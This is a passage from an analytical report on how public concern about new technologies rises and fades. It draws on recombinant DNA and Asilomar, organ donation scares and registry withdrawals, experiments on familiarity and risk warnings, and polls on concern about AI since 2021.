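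Berg believes that people lost interest in a ban when they saw the prospect of commercial products. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to exploit it. But the bills multiplied after both events, so commercial promise did not prevent the political fight, and Genentech's highly successful stock market debut in October 1980 came too late to have ended it. Yi finds that commerce changed what scientists argued about. By the late 1970s, complaints about how patents and regulation affected competition and laboratory life were crowding out worries about safety. This is good evidence about scientists' concerns, but it doesn't show what the public thought.

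Concern may also have moved to a different use of the same technology. In 1982 researchers proposed spraying crops with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage, and the Office of Technology Assessment later reported that this made ecological issues more important. In the 1970s people had feared an accidental escape, but now scientists wanted to release organisms deliberately. In the 1986 survey, 82% would have permitted small outdoor experiments, but only 42% thought companies should be allowed to release engineered organisms on a large scale. Disputes over genetically modified food followed. In 1995 religious leaders from 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes and engineered animals. Nobody tracked the same people from one dispute to the next, so we don't know whether the people who had worried earlier turned to the new issues or different people took them up.

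Private papers and interviews are the best evidence on these questions because they record the order of events and what people said when they had no audience to persuade. No poll would have revealed that Berg had written a reassuring letter and put it away, or that the university was seeking a patent while its scientists observed a moratorium. But archives overrepresent people who kept files and gave interviews. A Cambridge resident who worried about the Harvard laboratory left no record of whether that worry faded after a year or lasted.

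### Did Asilomar earn the public's trust?

Berg thought that the scientists gained public trust by raising the alarm themselves and accepting strict rules. He also valued the presence of journalists at Asilomar, because without them the conference might have looked like "a secretive meeting of scientists". In the short run, though, this openness spread the alarm, and the dispute became national after Americans read the journalists' reports. Watson concluded that the moratorium had been a "silly emotional response".

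The critics object to who took part and what they discussed. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that the conference considered only experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored both misuse and commercial uses. Nearly everyone with a vote stood to benefit if research continued, and the organizers left out seemingly relevant experts in public health and the environment. The organizers had hoped to avoid a vote, and they edited the statement after the participants had approved it. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they believed, but both men disliked the process, which may have affected their account.

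Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics off the agenda deliberately, because there was little time and altering human genes was too remote to discuss usefully. That is a reasonable defense of a short meeting about laboratory accidents, but a less convincing answer to Mertz and Signer, who had worried about human genetic engineering before Asilomar and had no other forum where their objections could have affected the rules. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke on the last evening, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" they were not competent to make alone.

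Survey evidence for Berg's claim is weak. In 1986, Americans thought university scientists were better able than federal agencies to assess the risks of genetic engineering, as Berg would have hoped. But without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether Asilomar produced that trust, and it did not extend to the government bodies that enforced the rules. Most people said they would be inclined to believe an environmental group over a federal agency if the two disagreed about a risk.

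The Cambridge review board is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if outsiders had taken part. Many scientists feared that laypeople would shut the research down. After months of visits, testimony and a debate between Nobel laureates, the board of residents recommended that the research proceed under rules much like the ones scientists had helped to write. But the board was judging rules that already existed, and its members might have written quite different ones if the city had asked them to start in 1974.

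## What donors and hospitals did about organ transplantation

The dispute over recombinant DNA left little record of what ordinary people thought. Organ transplantation has a better record because it depends on them agreeing to become donors. Hospitals count transplants, and registries count the people who sign up and those who later withdraw.

Heart transplants have raised two fears since the 1960s. Some people thought the operations were failing experiments on dying patients, and others thought surgeons might take organs from donors who were not yet dead.

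The fear about donors depends on what counts as death. According to ABC News' *People opt out of organ donation programs*, doctors can declare cardiac death when heartbeat and breathing have stopped and nobody can restore them, and brain death when the entire brain has permanently stopped working, usually after a severe injury or a stroke. Machines can keep a brain-dead person's heart beating, which keeps the organs usable, and most donated organs come from such donors. But a relative at the bedside sees a warm body with a moving chest and has to take the doctors' word that the person is dead.

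Better results should reassure people who saw heart transplants as reckless experiments, since a patient who thrives with a new heart is good evidence that the operation works. They should do little to reassure people who worry about donors, because the patient's recovery isn't evidence that the donor was dead.

### The rush of 1968 and the British pause

In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant. His patient, Louis Washkansky, died 18 days later. *The public you want, the public you get* (Kögel, 2024) describes how the press still made Barnard a superstar and Washkansky the most famous patient in the world. Readers of the British newspaper The Sun argued about who deserved to be saved and who should decide, and paid little attention to the poor prognosis. Surgeons around the world performed heart transplants in 1968.

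So excitement came before most of the alarm. In Britain, the surgeon Donald Ross began transplanting hearts in 1968, and his patients' deaths turned colleagues and the press against the operation. The satirical magazine Private Eye mocked his team on its cover. *Follow Your Heart* (Park and English, 2023) reports that heart donations fell sharply and kidney donations fell too. Surgeons had been transplanting kidneys successfully since 1954, so donors' distrust had spread to an older operation that worked.

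In 1973 Britain's chief medical officer declared a moratorium on heart transplants, when doctors in many countries had become wary of them. Public distrust was only one reason. A planning unit of the British Medical Association had argued that the operation was risky and expensive, could help only a handful of desperate patients, and would take staff and money from other care. Officials might have refused to pay for it even if nobody had been frightened. The absence of operations in those years is therefore good evidence of what doctors and officials thought, but weak evidence of what the public thought.

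Terence English, a surgeon at Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, ended the pause in 1979. His first patient that year died after 17 days, and a government advisory panel concluded that the program did not deserve funding. His second, Keith Castle, lived for more than five years. Two more operations succeeded before the end of the year. A charity and then a local millionaire paid for further transplants while the government studied the costs and benefits. The study found "little doubt of the effectiveness of the procedure", and regular public funding began in 1983. At each step, funding came after good results, as we would expect if the main objection had been that the operation didn't work.

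Good transplant results could not solve the shortage of donors. English recalls that the kidney surgeon Roy Calne seemed to worry that asking families for hearts would leave him with fewer kidneys. Calne adopted a policy of not retrieving kidneys when the family had also agreed to donate the heart. English co-wrote the article and is describing a quarrel with a rival, so this is one side of the story. But Calne had some reason to worry, given what had happened to kidney donation after 1968.

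### Three decades without heart transplants in Japan

Japan also had its first heart transplant in 1968, at Sapporo Medical College, and did not have another until 1999. It had no official standard for brain death at the time of the first operation. Critics suspected a conflict of interest, and some people considered removing the donor's heart murder. *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* (Sato, Akabayashi and Kai, 2005) describes what followed.

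Surgeons in Japan continued to transplant kidneys and livers with families' consent, but they could face legal action for using organs from brain-dead donors. In 1984 a team at Tsukuba University transplanted a kidney and a pancreas from a brain-dead donor, and a patients' rights group filed a murder charge against the team. The health ministry announced criteria for diagnosing brain death in 1985, but said doctors could not use them to declare a patient dead. In 1992 a government commission split over whether society had reached a consensus on brain death.

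The law that finally permitted transplants from brain-dead donors in Japan passed in October 1997. It required the donor's written consent both to the transplant and to being declared dead by the brain-death standard, and in practice the family could still refuse. Surgeons at Osaka University Hospital performed the first heart transplant under the law in 1999. By 2002 Japan had recorded only 15 transplants from brain-dead donors.

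Japanese public opinion changed long before the number of heart transplants did. Acceptance of brain death had been rising since the early 1980s, while disapproval declined only slightly. Support for transplants from brain-dead donors also rose, but so did opposition, as undecided people took sides. The number of heart transplants was zero every year, so it gave no sign of these changes.

Seeing transplants performed may have helped people decide what they thought. When Sato and colleagues surveyed the public in 2002, about half of respondents said they had formed their opinion around the time of the law or the first transplants under it, and 30% were still undecided. Sato and colleagues suggest that some people had been waiting to see whether the technology would succeed. But only about a third of recipients returned the questionnaire, and people are poor at remembering when they formed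 an opinion.

It is harder to explain why Japan took so much longer than Britain. Sato and colleagues list distrust of doctors after 1968, traditional views of death and the body, and politicians' insistence on broad consensus before acting. Britain's first attempt was also discredited, but British doctors had formal guidance on diagnosing brain death by 1976. Japanese surgeons faced possible prosecution for another two decades. This suggests the law was an important cause of the delay, though public distrust may be part of why the law took so long to change.

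### Near-universal approval and partial registration

Americans have overwhelmingly supported organ donation since at least 1993. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, reports in its *2012 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Behaviors* (2013) that Gallup found support among 93.5% of adults in 1993, 92.9% in 2005 and 94.9% in 2012. The share who strongly supported it rose from 39.4% in 2005 to 48.8% in 2012.

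Far fewer people had agreed to become donors than approved of donation. In 2005, 53.1% said they had given permission on a driver's license, on a donor card or through a registry, and 62.3% said so in 2012. About a third of adults in 2012 therefore approved of donation but had not signed up. The rise in registration isn't clear evidence of growing trust, because many states had created registries between those years and advertised them at motor vehicle offices.

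Fear does not seem to explain most of the gap. Gallup asked people who wanted to donate, but would not join their state's registry, for their reasons. The most common answers were that they had no particular reason, hadn't thought about it or needed more information. Only about 5% said they distrusted doctors, for example because they feared that doctors might take their organs unlawfully or try less hard to keep them alive. Among people who did not want to donate, more said they were undecided, medically unsuitable or not interested than gave any other reason.

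Americans expressed much more doubt when asked less directly. Gallup asked whether a brain-dead person can recover, which is impossible if the diagnosis is correct. The share who strongly disagreed that recovery is possible fell from 45.3% in 2005 to 34.3% in 2012, while enthusiasm for donation grew. By 2012, two-thirds of Americans were less than certain that brain death was final, even though nearly all of them supported organ donation, which usually depended on that diagnosis.

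These doubts had little effect unless something reminded people of them. People who were unsure whether brain death was final could still tick the donor box on a driver's license application and never think about it again. A news report that a supposed donor had woken up would give them a reason to reconsider.

### Britain in 1980

The British public had a reason to reconsider organ transplantation in 1980, soon after heart transplants began to succeed in Britain. Panorama, a prime-time BBC current affairs program, questioned whether doctors' tests for brain death were valid. *Media content analysis of the introduction of a "soft opt-out" system* (Dallimore, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) reports, citing earlier research, that referrals of possible donors took 15 months to return to their previous level.

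English's successful heart transplants were removing the basis for the fear that recipients would not survive, just as the fear that donors might not really be dead revived. Panorama had raised that second fear with its viewers, and English's successes did not address it.

Referrals recovered much faster than Japanese support for nuclear power, which took a decade to recover after Fukushima. But hospital staff make the referrals, so the drop may have happened partly because doctors became reluctant to approach grieving families or doubted the tests. The return of referrals after 15 months also doesn't prove that the public had stopped worrying, since viewers may just have stopped thinking about the program.

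News can also increase donation. In Italy, donations rose after the widely reported case of a seven-year-old boy who was killed in a shooting and whose organs went to other patients. Donors seem to respond strongly to vivid individual cases, both those that encourage donation and those that discourage it.

### American withdrawals in 2024 and 2025

In the autumn of 2024, a congressional hearing and later news reports described a Kentucky man whose organs were nearly removed for donation in 2021. According to the early reports, doctors had declared him dead, and he woke up on the way to the operating room. The surgery did not go ahead, and he survived. Donate Life America, a nonprofit that runs a national donor registry, counted an average of 170 people a day taking their names off it in the week after the coverage, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023.

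The reports had a similar effect in France, where the law presumes everyone is a donor unless they register a refusal. ABC News reported that refusals there rose from about 100 a day to 1,000. The French had learned almost nothing new about their own hospitals, but they took one case abroad as a warning about the whole practice, an example of what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value.

A larger wave of withdrawals followed in July 2025. On July 20, The New York Times published its second article about rushed attempts to remove organs. *Mass Exodus from Organ Donor Registries* (2025), a Newsweek report, cites national registry figures showing that withdrawals rose from 52 per day a week before the article to 412 per day after it.

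| Registry | Before | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States, national registry, 2024 | about 17 removals a day (same week of 2023) | 170 a day |
| France, refusal registry, 2024 | about 100 refusals a day | 1,000 a day |
| United States, national registry, July 2025 | 52 removals a day | 412 a day |

The national figures leave out many withdrawals because states keep their own registries. The Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* reports that Texas recorded more than 4,200 withdrawals between July 20 and 27, or over 500 a day. Arizona had its highest monthly total ever.

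The 2025 baseline of 52 a day was about three times the 2023 rate, possibly because the scare of 2024 had never fully subsided. The first Times article, already published by then, may also have raised the 2025 baseline, and the two baselines come from different times of year.

### Official findings and the transplant groups' reply

The day after the July article, the federal health department, HHS, announced the results of its own investigation. It had reviewed 351 cases handled by the organization that arranges donations in Kentucky and parts of two neighboring states. Investigators found "concerning features" in 103 of them, including 73 in which the patient had neurological signs incompatible with donation. At least 28 patients may not have been dead when the procurement process began.

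These numbers are alarming, but the investigators reviewed only authorized donations that were never completed. The 103 cases were 29% of that group, so the figure does not mean that 29% of donors are in danger. "Procurement" also covers preparations made long before surgery. In donation after circulatory death, which HRSA defines as recovery of organs after the heart and lungs have stopped, planning can begin while a patient with a fatal injury is still on life support. A sign of life at that stage may mean that the prognosis was wrong, not that surgeons were about to operate on someone they had declared dead.

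Transplant organizations replied that the danger was very rare and that the coverage was doing harm. In 2024 Ginny Bumgardner, who led the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, said that in 30 years she had never seen an original declaration of death prove wrong. In 2025 the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, which represents the nonprofits that arrange donations, accused the Times of leaving out critical context. It later blamed "widespread misinformation and confusion" for the loss of tens of thousands of registered donors. The federal findings show that people had real failures to worry about, though misinformation may also have caused some withdrawals.

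### How much did the withdrawals matter?

The number of deceased organ donors fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* reports that American hospitals performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024, out of roughly 28,000 a year. Transplants from living donors increased by about 100, so transplants from deceased donors must have fallen by about 216. Transplants of all organs still rose, from 48,150 to just over 49,000. A group that campaigns for more living donation analyzed the kidney data and attributed the fall to mistrust.

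The people who left registries can account for only a small part of that drop. Suppose 100,000 people withdrew, which is probably generous. About 1% of them would die in a typical year, and only about 1% of deaths occur in a way that allows donation. The expected loss is

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10 donors a year

A donor can give at most two kidneys, so a fall of 216 kidneys means at least 108 fewer donors. If fear caused most of that fall, it must have done so mainly in other ways, such as by leading more families to refuse when hospitals asked them to donate.

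Public fear may not have caused most of the decline. HRSA had ordered stronger safeguards for circulatory-death donors in May 2025, before the July article, and procurement groups under federal scrutiny may have stopped cases they would once have pursued. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) also notes that thousands of organs from willing donors go unrecovered or unused each year. A small change in that number could hide an effect of public fear on transplant totals, or be mistaken for one.

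Even the cause of the withdrawals is uncertain. AOPO blamed the newspaper, but the health secretary called his department's findings "horrifying" one day after the article appeared. The two events were too close together for daily counts to separate their effects.

### New rules in 2026

It is not yet clear whether donors' trust recovered in 2026, but the rules changed. In March, CMS (2026), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance barring procurement groups from influencing when doctors withdraw life support or declare death. In August, the government moved to shut down the Kentucky group, now called Network for Hope. ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) reports that the group strongly disagreed and planned to appeal.

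The board of the national transplant network has also approved safeguards for donation after circulatory death. HRSA's *OPTN Board Approves Policy Changes for Donation after Circulatory Death* lists a formal way for families and staff to pause a donation, mandatory reporting of unplanned pauses, and a wait of at least five minutes between the end of circulation and the start of organ recovery. But another change could arouse suspicion. Stein (2026), in *Are you an organ donor?*, reports that transplant teams are now allowed to raise donation before families have decided whether to continue life support, which the rules used to forbid.

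These reforms could restore trust, as Vermont's labels seem to have done for genetically modified food. They will also make future donation figures harder to interpret. If families and nurses use the new right to pause, some donations that would once have gone ahead will stop, so the number of donors could fall even while trust rises.

### What withdrawals reveal that polls miss

An opinion poll would probably have missed the withdrawals of 2024 and 2025. If 62% of American adults are registered, as in 2012, that is around 150 million people. A loss of 100,000 would be one in 1,500, or less than one person in a typical poll of 1,000. Many of those who left might also have told a pollster that they still approved of organ donation in general, even if they no longer trusted doctors with their own bodies.

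Registries also record the date of each withdrawal, so they can show a reaction that lasts only a week. Gallup's three surveys were years apart and would have missed the rise and fall of a scare like the one in 1980. Leaving a registry takes more effort than answering a survey, so it is better evidence of fear.

But a jump in withdrawals is mostly evidence of how the most worried people reacted. In 2025, removals rose to eight times their earlier rate, while well over 99% of registered donors stayed registered. Many of them may have been just as frightened but never got around to removing their names, the way many supporters of donation never got around to signing up.

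Hospital data would be better evidence of whether fear or official caution reduced donation in 2025. If it was fear, a larger share of families should have refused after the July reports. If it was caution, that share should have stayed about the same while procurement groups stopped more cases on their own.

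## Experiments on familiarity, use and warnings

The withdrawals from donor registries and the recent rise in support for nuclear power each had at least two possible causes. Experiments can separate causes like these. Researchers assign people to groups at random, show each group something different, and compare their answers. The groups start out alike on average, so any difference too large to be chance must come from what the researchers varied. The drawback is that concern about a technology changes over years, while most participants give researchers less than an hour.

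### Does age alone make a technology look better?

People may accept a technology simply because it has been around all their lives. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, tested this with aerogel, an ultralight porous material so little known that they could give it a false age. Half of the roughly 400 adults in the study read that aerogel appeared 15 years before they were born, and the other half read that it appeared 15 years after. Everyone then rated its effect on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Those who thought aerogel came before them rated it 0.25 standard deviations higher, a difference large enough to move an average person from the middle of a group to about its 60th percentile.

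The result is uncertain. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025) repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes both zero and the original effect. A study of that size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten. Averaging the two estimates gives roughly 0.17, so the effect is probably small if it exists. Both of Wu's groups rated aerogel slightly positively, so the experiment measures the appeal of an inoffensive material, not whether a technology's age calms fear.

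Smiley and Fisher's other three studies used real technologies. People were more positive about inventions older than their earliest memories than about inventions whose arrival they remembered. These results are correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign birth years. If the pattern is real, concern would fade mostly through generational replacement, because people who remember life before a technology would keep their reservations about it. That would be slow for chatbots, since the first people born after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 will not turn 18 until late 2040.

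Other experiments suggest a simpler preference for things that have lasted. Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition* describes five studies by the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall. They told 91 students that acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old, and the older students were told it was, the better they thought it was. Another 29 students found a painting more attractive when they read that it dated from 1905 instead of 2005. Students also preferred the taste of a chocolate when told it was first sold in 1937 instead of 2003.

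These samples were small, and judging a painting is different from judging a hazard. Wu's data on aerogel also don't support this preference. Older participants read earlier invention dates, because the dates were based on their birth years, but they did not rate aerogel any higher. Eidelman and his colleagues were still right to worry that longevity might lend legitimacy to bad practices, such as torture. If people approve of things partly because they have lasted, their approval is poor evidence that normalization was warranted.

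### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Familiarity can also mean knowing more. For *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans in December 2006 about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Four in five had heard little or nothing about it, yet nine in ten had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Their gut feeling about it, good or bad, predicted that opinion better than anything else the researchers measured.

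The researchers gave 350 of these people two paragraphs to read first. One listed possible benefits, such as new medical treatments, and the other listed possible dangers, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe in. Overall, the information changed opinions little. Of the people who read nothing, 53% thought the benefits were greater and 36% thought the risks were, compared with 57% and 38% of those who read the paragraphs.

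But people with different values moved in different directions. The researchers had asked participants how they thought society should work. Individualists want markets and private initiative left alone, while communitarians want society to secure its members' basic needs. Hierarchs accept fixed differences of rank, and egalitarians reject them. On this four-point scale, a higher score means more benefit relative to risk:

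| Outlook | Read nothing | Read both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Communitarians began slightly more favorable than individualists and ended clearly less favorable. Liberals and conservatives switched order in the same way. The shifts are small, though, and the statistical tests were lenient. The split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level on a one-sided test. The researchers also measured opinion only once, right after people read the paragraphs.

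In the same survey, 83% of people who already knew a lot about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who knew little or nothing. But giving two paragraphs of facts to those who knew little barely changed their average score. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* argues that commentators who conclude from such a gap that knowledge reassures people confuse cause and effect, because people who already like technology are the ones who read about it. The experiment can't rule out that years of learning would slowly reassure people, but it does show that the gap in the poll is no evidence for this.

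*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. In one, people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts with familiar values argued on both sides, people's views converged. The other experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Describing how it could remove arsenic from groundwater or protect against biological weapons made people think nanotechnology was riskier, apparently because their fear of arsenic or weapons carried over to the technology. A company that advertises its AI as a defense against cyberattacks could likewise make people think the AI is riskier.

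Kahan and colleagues forecast that opinion on nanotechnology could polarize as it had on nuclear power, unless communicators found a way to prevent it. But such divisions can fade. Nuclear power is not a strongly partisan issue in America today.

### Does using AI lower concern?

People who use AI a lot are often less worried about it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) reports a moderate association of this kind among college and university students. The heavier users were also more optimistic and excited. This may be because worried people avoid AI.

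Such avoidance can create a large gap between users and non-users. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people in 100 are worried about AI, and that 30% of the worried and 60% of the unworried use it. Then 18 of the 42 users are worried (43%), compared with 42 of the 58 non-users (72%). A survey would find a gap of nearly 30 points even though using AI had not changed anyone's mind.

Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Americans who had heard more about the cars liked them better, but they may have paid attention because they already liked the idea. Questioning passengers before and after a ride is a better test, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, but it still needs a control group of volunteers who answer twice without riding. Suppose the share who call the cars unsafe falls from 40% to 25% among those who ride, and from 40% to 35% in the control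 group. The ride then accounts for ten of the 15 points. The people most afraid of the cars are also unlikely to volunteer, and their reactions matter most for whether opposition fades.

Even if a ride reassures passengers, it gives them little evidence about safety. By the same arithmetic as for the recombinant DNA studies, 100 rides without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 3% per ride. A car with a far lower crash rate could still be much too dangerous to allow on the road.

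Randomly assigning people to use AI is the surest way to test whether use lowers concern. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) comes close to this. In its experiment, groups of people received different AI tools on social media and answered questions about AI before and after. On one of the questions, none of the four tools changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount. The estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.23, each with a margin of error of about 0.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The questions included whether AI can reduce misinformation and whether it needs regulation, which don't directly measure how worried people are.

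*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports a longer experiment, which asked one group to use an AI system for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day while a comparison group used AI as usual. Weekly surveys over five weeks measured how attached people felt to the AI and how much they depended on it. Attachment doesn't measure concern, because someone could become attached to a chatbot and also more worried about what chatbots do to people. The design is good, and adding a weekly question about worry would make it a direct test of whether regular use changes concern.

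Following people for longer doesn't solve the problem if they choose how much to use AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) surveyed Chinese painters every year from 2021 to 2025 about their use of AI and their career fears. Image generators improved greatly over that period, so a change in the painters' attitudes could reflect their own experience with AI, the better tools or competition from other people using them.

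There is still no good experimental evidence that using AI makes people less concerned about it. National polls also show no fall in concern as chatbots have spread. But using AI could still be reassuring people while news about it alarms them, leaving overall concern unchanged.

### What warnings do

Far more experiments have tested warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set, three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

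The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The control group read nothing, so part of these effects may come from reading anything about AI.

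Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction crowds out worry about harms that AI already causes, as some critics fear. If it did, ratings of present harms should have fallen among people who read about catastrophe. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
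| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after correction. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. This is fairly good evidence against a large crowding-out effect on what individuals believe, though the responses were ratings rather than rankings. Crowding out is more likely where attention is scarce, such as when a newspaper chooses its front page or a legislature sets its agenda, and a headline experiment can't test that.

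Longer warnings also have an immediate effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans packets of articles about AI and questioned them before and after. Most packets differed only in whether they described AI in human terms, for example as something that thinks and makes decisions. This wording made no substantial difference to people's views. But 97 people read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially during a session that averaged 38 minutes.

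A live argument can also change people's views, at least among those who come to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

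This is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience chose to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. There was also no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Within the audience, responses differed by prior knowledge. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

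Working AI experts may be just as hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If warnings mostly persuade people who haven't heard them before, they should become less effective as the arguments become familiar, unless new events give people a reason to listen again.

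### Which messages move people

Campaigners who want to mobilize the public tested 18 warning messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. The campaigners conclude that extinction is not an effective theme.

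That goes further than their test supports. People may find a message about jobs compelling because they already agree with it, so hearing it again wouldn't change their view. A message about extinction may seem less compelling than one about jobs and still raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. The researchers' own focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

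Extinction may do badly because it feels remote. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make remote risks other than AI feel close. They had people spend about six minutes co-writing a story about their own lives with an AI system that had details of their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine.

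Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effects on policy views differed much more, with support rising by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for protecting satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing, but they had also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, the gain in support came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. A vivid story about AI might therefore make catastrophe feel real to many people but change few minds about AI safety measures, particularly once political parties have taken opposing positions.

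### From an hour to a decade

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinion immediately after the warning, and none of them reports surveying the same people again later. Suppose the headlines raise a rating by 0.28 points and the effect then decays. After four weeks, less than 0.02 points would remain if the half-life were one week, but 0.27 would remain if it were one year. Measurements taken on the day of the experiment can't distinguish these cases. The warning hardly matters if its effect fades that quickly, but with the slower decay, regular warnings could keep concern high for years.

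Follow-ups need more participants because a fading effect is harder to detect. An experiment needs about 250 people in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. If half of that effect has worn off by the follow-up, it needs about 1,000 in each group, and some of the original participants will have stopped responding.

Adding up the results of short experiments would not give a forecast for a decade. Participants usually receive one message that nobody contradicts, whereas real warnings draw replies. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, people became less willing to sign petitions about AI after seeing competing arguments. Outside an experiment, people also talk to each other and hear from politicians and companies that are reacting to public opinion, which could magnify a small effect or cancel it. Hou and colleagues point out that the human-sounding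 language, which had no effect in one sitting, might matter after years of exposure.

Short experiments are better for testing the assumptions behind a forecast. Balanced facts divided people over nanotechnology, which counts against the assumption that concern about AI will fade as people learn more about it. A few headlines about extinction did affect ordinary people, so a forecast can't assume that such talk has no effect on them.

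Researchers could run a longer test when a technology reaches some places before others. If a self-driving taxi service opens in one city several years before it opens in a similar one, they can ask residents of both cities the same questions throughout that period, as economists did when Vermont required labels on genetically modified food before other states. The comparison would include people who would never volunteer for a ride, and it would last long enough to include a crash.

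## Polls on concern about AI since 2021

Experiments on AI have followed people for a few weeks at most, but pollsters have been repeating some questions about it for five years. The most regular series appears in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Pew asks Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
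|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and has barely changed since. As concern rose, the share of people with mixed feelings fell by ten percentage points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five.

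The decay formula gives a simple test of whether concern is fading. Suppose 2023 was a peak, and concern has since been falling toward its 2021 level with a half-life of five years. In 2026 it would be

37 + 15 × 0.5^(3/5) ≈ 47%

Pew found 52%, and the five-point difference is about twice what chance could easily explain. If concern had a half-life of two years, it would have been 42%. Concern about AI in daily life is therefore not returning quickly to its old level. But 2023 may not have been a peak like the one that follows an accident. Many people may have formed an opinion once they had a product to judge, and if so, there is less reason to expect a decline.

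Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, so people can answer it while thinking only of homework or fake videos. It also groups people who lean slightly toward worry with people who are terrified, so the worried half of the country could have become much more worried since 2023 without changing the result.

### Other repeated questions

Most other American trends show rising concern. They come from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Gallup question to workers, which Saad (2026) describes in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

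| What people said | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
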